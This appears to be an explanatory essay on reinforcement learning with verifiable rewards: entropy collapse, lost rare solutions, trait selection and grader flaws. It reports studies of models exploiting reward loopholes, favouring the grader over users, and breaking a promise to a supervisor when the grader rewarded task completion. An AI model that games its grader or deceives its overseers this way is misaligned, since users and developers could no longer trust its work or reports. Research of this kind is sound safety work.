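Much of this training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

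A small example shows how this can reduce variety even among correct answers. Suppose a model has three ways of answering a question, two of them correct. The model assigns each a number, its logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A small step in the direction that most increases expected reward changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. The average reward here is 0.7, which gives:

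| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.18 | +0.079 |
| Rare correct method | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.03 | −0.002 |
| Wrong method | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | −0.077 |

The last two columns are per unit of step size. Both correct methods receive the full reward, but the common one gains probability so quickly that the rare one becomes less likely.

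*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related result for networks in which training on one response also changes the probability of others. The change in a response's probability is again proportional to its current probability. The paper concludes that a correct but less general strategy can receive a negative incentive, so training replaces it with other strategies.

Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy. At each point $s$ in a text, the entropy of the next token is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the tokens $a$ the model might write. If 100,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 11.5, using natural logarithms. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines a model's policy entropy as the average next-token entropy over the tokens of a response and over prompts.

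*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that policy entropy often drops rapidly during this kind of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy per token fell steadily from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of its per-token entropies. If these figures use natural logarithms, the entropy of a 1,000-token response fell from 188 to 70, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about 10^82 equally likely texts to a choice among about 10^30.

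Even 10^30 texts are far more than any run could sample, but most of them may differ only in wording. Entropy is a poor guide to how many distinct approaches remain. If a model uses one method 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, that choice adds only 0.056 to the response's entropy. If the total were 188, the second method could disappear without a noticeable change. The total could also fall by half because the model settled on one way of phrasing its answers. State entropy had a similar weakness as an objective for exploration.

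*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the drop in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, and controls entropy by weighting those tokens differently in training. It also identifies three factors that influence how entropy changes: the clipping threshold, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability; the use of responses from an older version of the model; and the diversity of the training data.

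High entropy alone does not produce useful exploration. *What Broke & Why* describes a policy with too much entropy as exploring but incoherent. If each token had a 1% chance of being nonsense, only about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would be free of nonsense. Random tokens fail for the same reason as random moves in a combination lock, where one wrong move spoils the whole sequence.

### Traits that training never samples

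The same arithmetic applies to traits that nobody grades, such as a habit of flattering the user. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies them with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, a small training step of size η changes the average level of a trait T by

$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r,T),$$

where r is the reward and the covariance measures how strongly the two vary together across responses.

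Suppose 20% of responses show a trait and earn 0.2 more reward on average than the rest. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. If only one response in a thousand shows the trait and the reward gap is the same, the covariance is about 0.0002, and selection is about 160 times weaker. If no response shows it, the covariance is zero.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation in a toy setting trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait could not rise or fall if no sampled action displayed it.

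A bad tendency that appears only in rare situations can therefore go uncorrected even if the grader would penalize it heavily. In a real network, training on other responses may still change the tendency as a side effect, without any reward guiding that change.

### Does training find solutions the base model would miss?

Studies of this question often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model can improve on its first attempt and get worse over many. Suppose there are two problems, and training makes the model more reliable on one but removes its rare successes on the other:

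| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds this pattern in mathematics. The losses are concentrated on prompts that the base model can solve, but too rarely for correct solutions to appear reliably in GRPO's groups. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of 16, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer. Every response in such a group gets the same score and therefore an advantage of zero, so the prompt provides no signal to preserve the solution. Meanwhile, training on other prompts continues to change the network.

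The paper's method reinforces correct answers only on prompts where the base model succeeds often enough, and keeps the model close to the base on riskier prompts. In a diagnostic study with 3,000 prompts, models trained with ordinary GRPO became unable to solve some problems that the base model could solve, while the modified method preserved the rare correct solutions. This result was consistent across random seeds.

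*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about what training can add. Its method samples many responses to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then uses a little guidance from a teacher on selected examples. Once some attempts succeed and others fail, reinforcement learning can use the difference between them to make the new way of reasoning reliable. This curriculum improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training.

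The two findings are compatible. In the first, exploration depends on what the model happens to sample, so rare solutions are easily lost, while in the second, the designers add help where sampling fails. The curriculum result therefore supports the view that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have found the same solutions without that help. A fall in pass@k on a fixed set of problems also does not rule out discoveries in longer training, where success on easier tasks makes harder ones reachable.

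### What stops designers from covering more

Training on a wider range of situations takes more money and time, especially when the model uses tools. A million episodes of ten minutes each take about 19 years of computing time, or a week on a thousand machines. The number of possible situations grows much faster than a budget can. Covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no features of a task takes about a million episodes, and each further feature doubles that number.

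Some actions, such as deleting a company's records or transferring a customer's savings, are too dangerous for a model to try in a real system. Designers can let it practise in an isolated copy, but wherever the copy responds differently from the real system, the model sees the wrong transitions. If it can tell the two apart, it can also learn to behave well only in the copy.

Unusual situations also tend to expose mistakes in the grader. Suppose a model solves a hard task once in ten million attempts, and the grader wrongly passes one in a million failed attempts. About ten of every eleven rewarded attempts will be failures. Searching longer does not improve this proportion, so training will mostly reinforce the behaviour that the grader wrongly passed.

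*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* examined what language models learn from such flaws, using four kinds of game that each had a loophole. The loopholes involved rules that applied only in some contexts, a measure that stood in for the real aim, access to the reward itself, and models grading their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. The games had loopholes by design, so the result does not indicate how common such flaws are in ordinary training.

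Designers also do not know which situations to include. They can vary the features they think of, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but a proxy may depend on one they never considered. For a language model, that feature could be a phrase that appears in every training task or a file that exists only on test machines. Regret-based selection, too, can only choose from situations its generator can produce.

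### A proxy that grew during training

Full coverage would not rule out one proxy, the goal of obtaining reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures a form of this goal in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Some of these models wrote about graders openly. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

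Such reasoning is an unreliable measure because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Putting a grader's supposed preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since the model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They invented claims, such as that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, and generated about 4,600 documents for each, including articles and internal memos that treated the claim as true. The three style choices they used have no right answer, so a model has little reason to switch apart from its belief about the grader.

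A change of style would still be ambiguous, because a model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers feature f and another party D prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses f, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

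If the first copy uses double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. To average over several features, the researchers use a log-odds version of the gap, which can still register changes in rates that start near 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version that should have favoured users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to the model, which had favoured the grader before the extra training and learned its new preference less well than the other two. This exception makes the absolute size of a gap harder to interpret than a change in the gap during training.

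The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Covering every combination of party pair, style feature and direction required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

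The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
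| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, so its honesty depended heavily on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Models that had learned to cheat also scored higher on the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two open models to exploit flaws in their tests. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that this difference matches Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to cheat.

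The evidence that reward-seeking grew during the o3 run is fairly strong for short programming tasks and the broken-promise test, but mixed for coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and for a set of more realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the results arose because later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found neither explanation adequate. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

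The result may also be specific to certain models or training methods. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that any amount of RLVR produces reward-seeking, but it does not undermine the o3 measurements, because it was a project for a training course and Olmo and o3 differ in many ways.

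### Why variety might favour seeking reward

The o3 experiment varied how much training a model had received, so it leaves open whether more varied training has a similar effect. The standard remedy for a proxy is to add situations where it conflicts with the true goal. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, but they did not test the argument by changing the range of training tasks.

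There is also a reason to expect variety to help reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates to divide equally among its environments. A rule that works in only one environment gets practice only there. A general strategy can improve everywhere, and practice elsewhere might count for a tenth as much as practice in the environment itself. For a typical environment, the effective amount of practice is then:

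| Environments | Local rule | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 |

Neither the local rule nor the general strategy has an advantage with one environment, but with a thousand, the general strategy gets a hundred times as much practice as the local rule, which gets hardly any.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. Each response either involves reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or does not, and each type has its own level of skill. The type that earns more reward becomes more common, which also gives it more practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with greater skill or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments strengthens it if its skill transfers well between them.

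In simulations of this model, reward-seeking could dominate even when it was initially very rare, provided there were enough environments. The number of environments needed followed a roughly straight line against the initial probability of reward-seeking on a log-log plot, so each halving of that probability multiplied the number needed by roughly the same factor.

These simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than direct skill at the tasks. They also treat reward-seeking as a single quantity and assume that learning a task directly does not improve a reward-seeker's skill. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and it ignores possible penalties for long reasoning, which could outweigh the benefit of thinking about the grader. It reports no experiments on language models, but proposes training the same model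 on one environment or many and measuring how its skills transfer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the toy model's hypothesis about variety, which the o3 results cannot do because all four checkpoints came from the same run.

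Doing what the developers intend is a general strategy, just as reward-seeking is. Both earn the same reward wherever the grader is right, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no clear advantage. But if 2% of environments give full marks only to responses the developers would reject, a model that always does what they intend loses 0.02 of average reward, while a perfect reward-seeker loses nothing. These unusual environments reduce the reward for pursuing the intended goal, whereas the small share of unusual maze levels reduced the reward for pursuing the proxy. Adding more environments helps only if their graders are reliable enough to reduce the share that reward the wrong responses.
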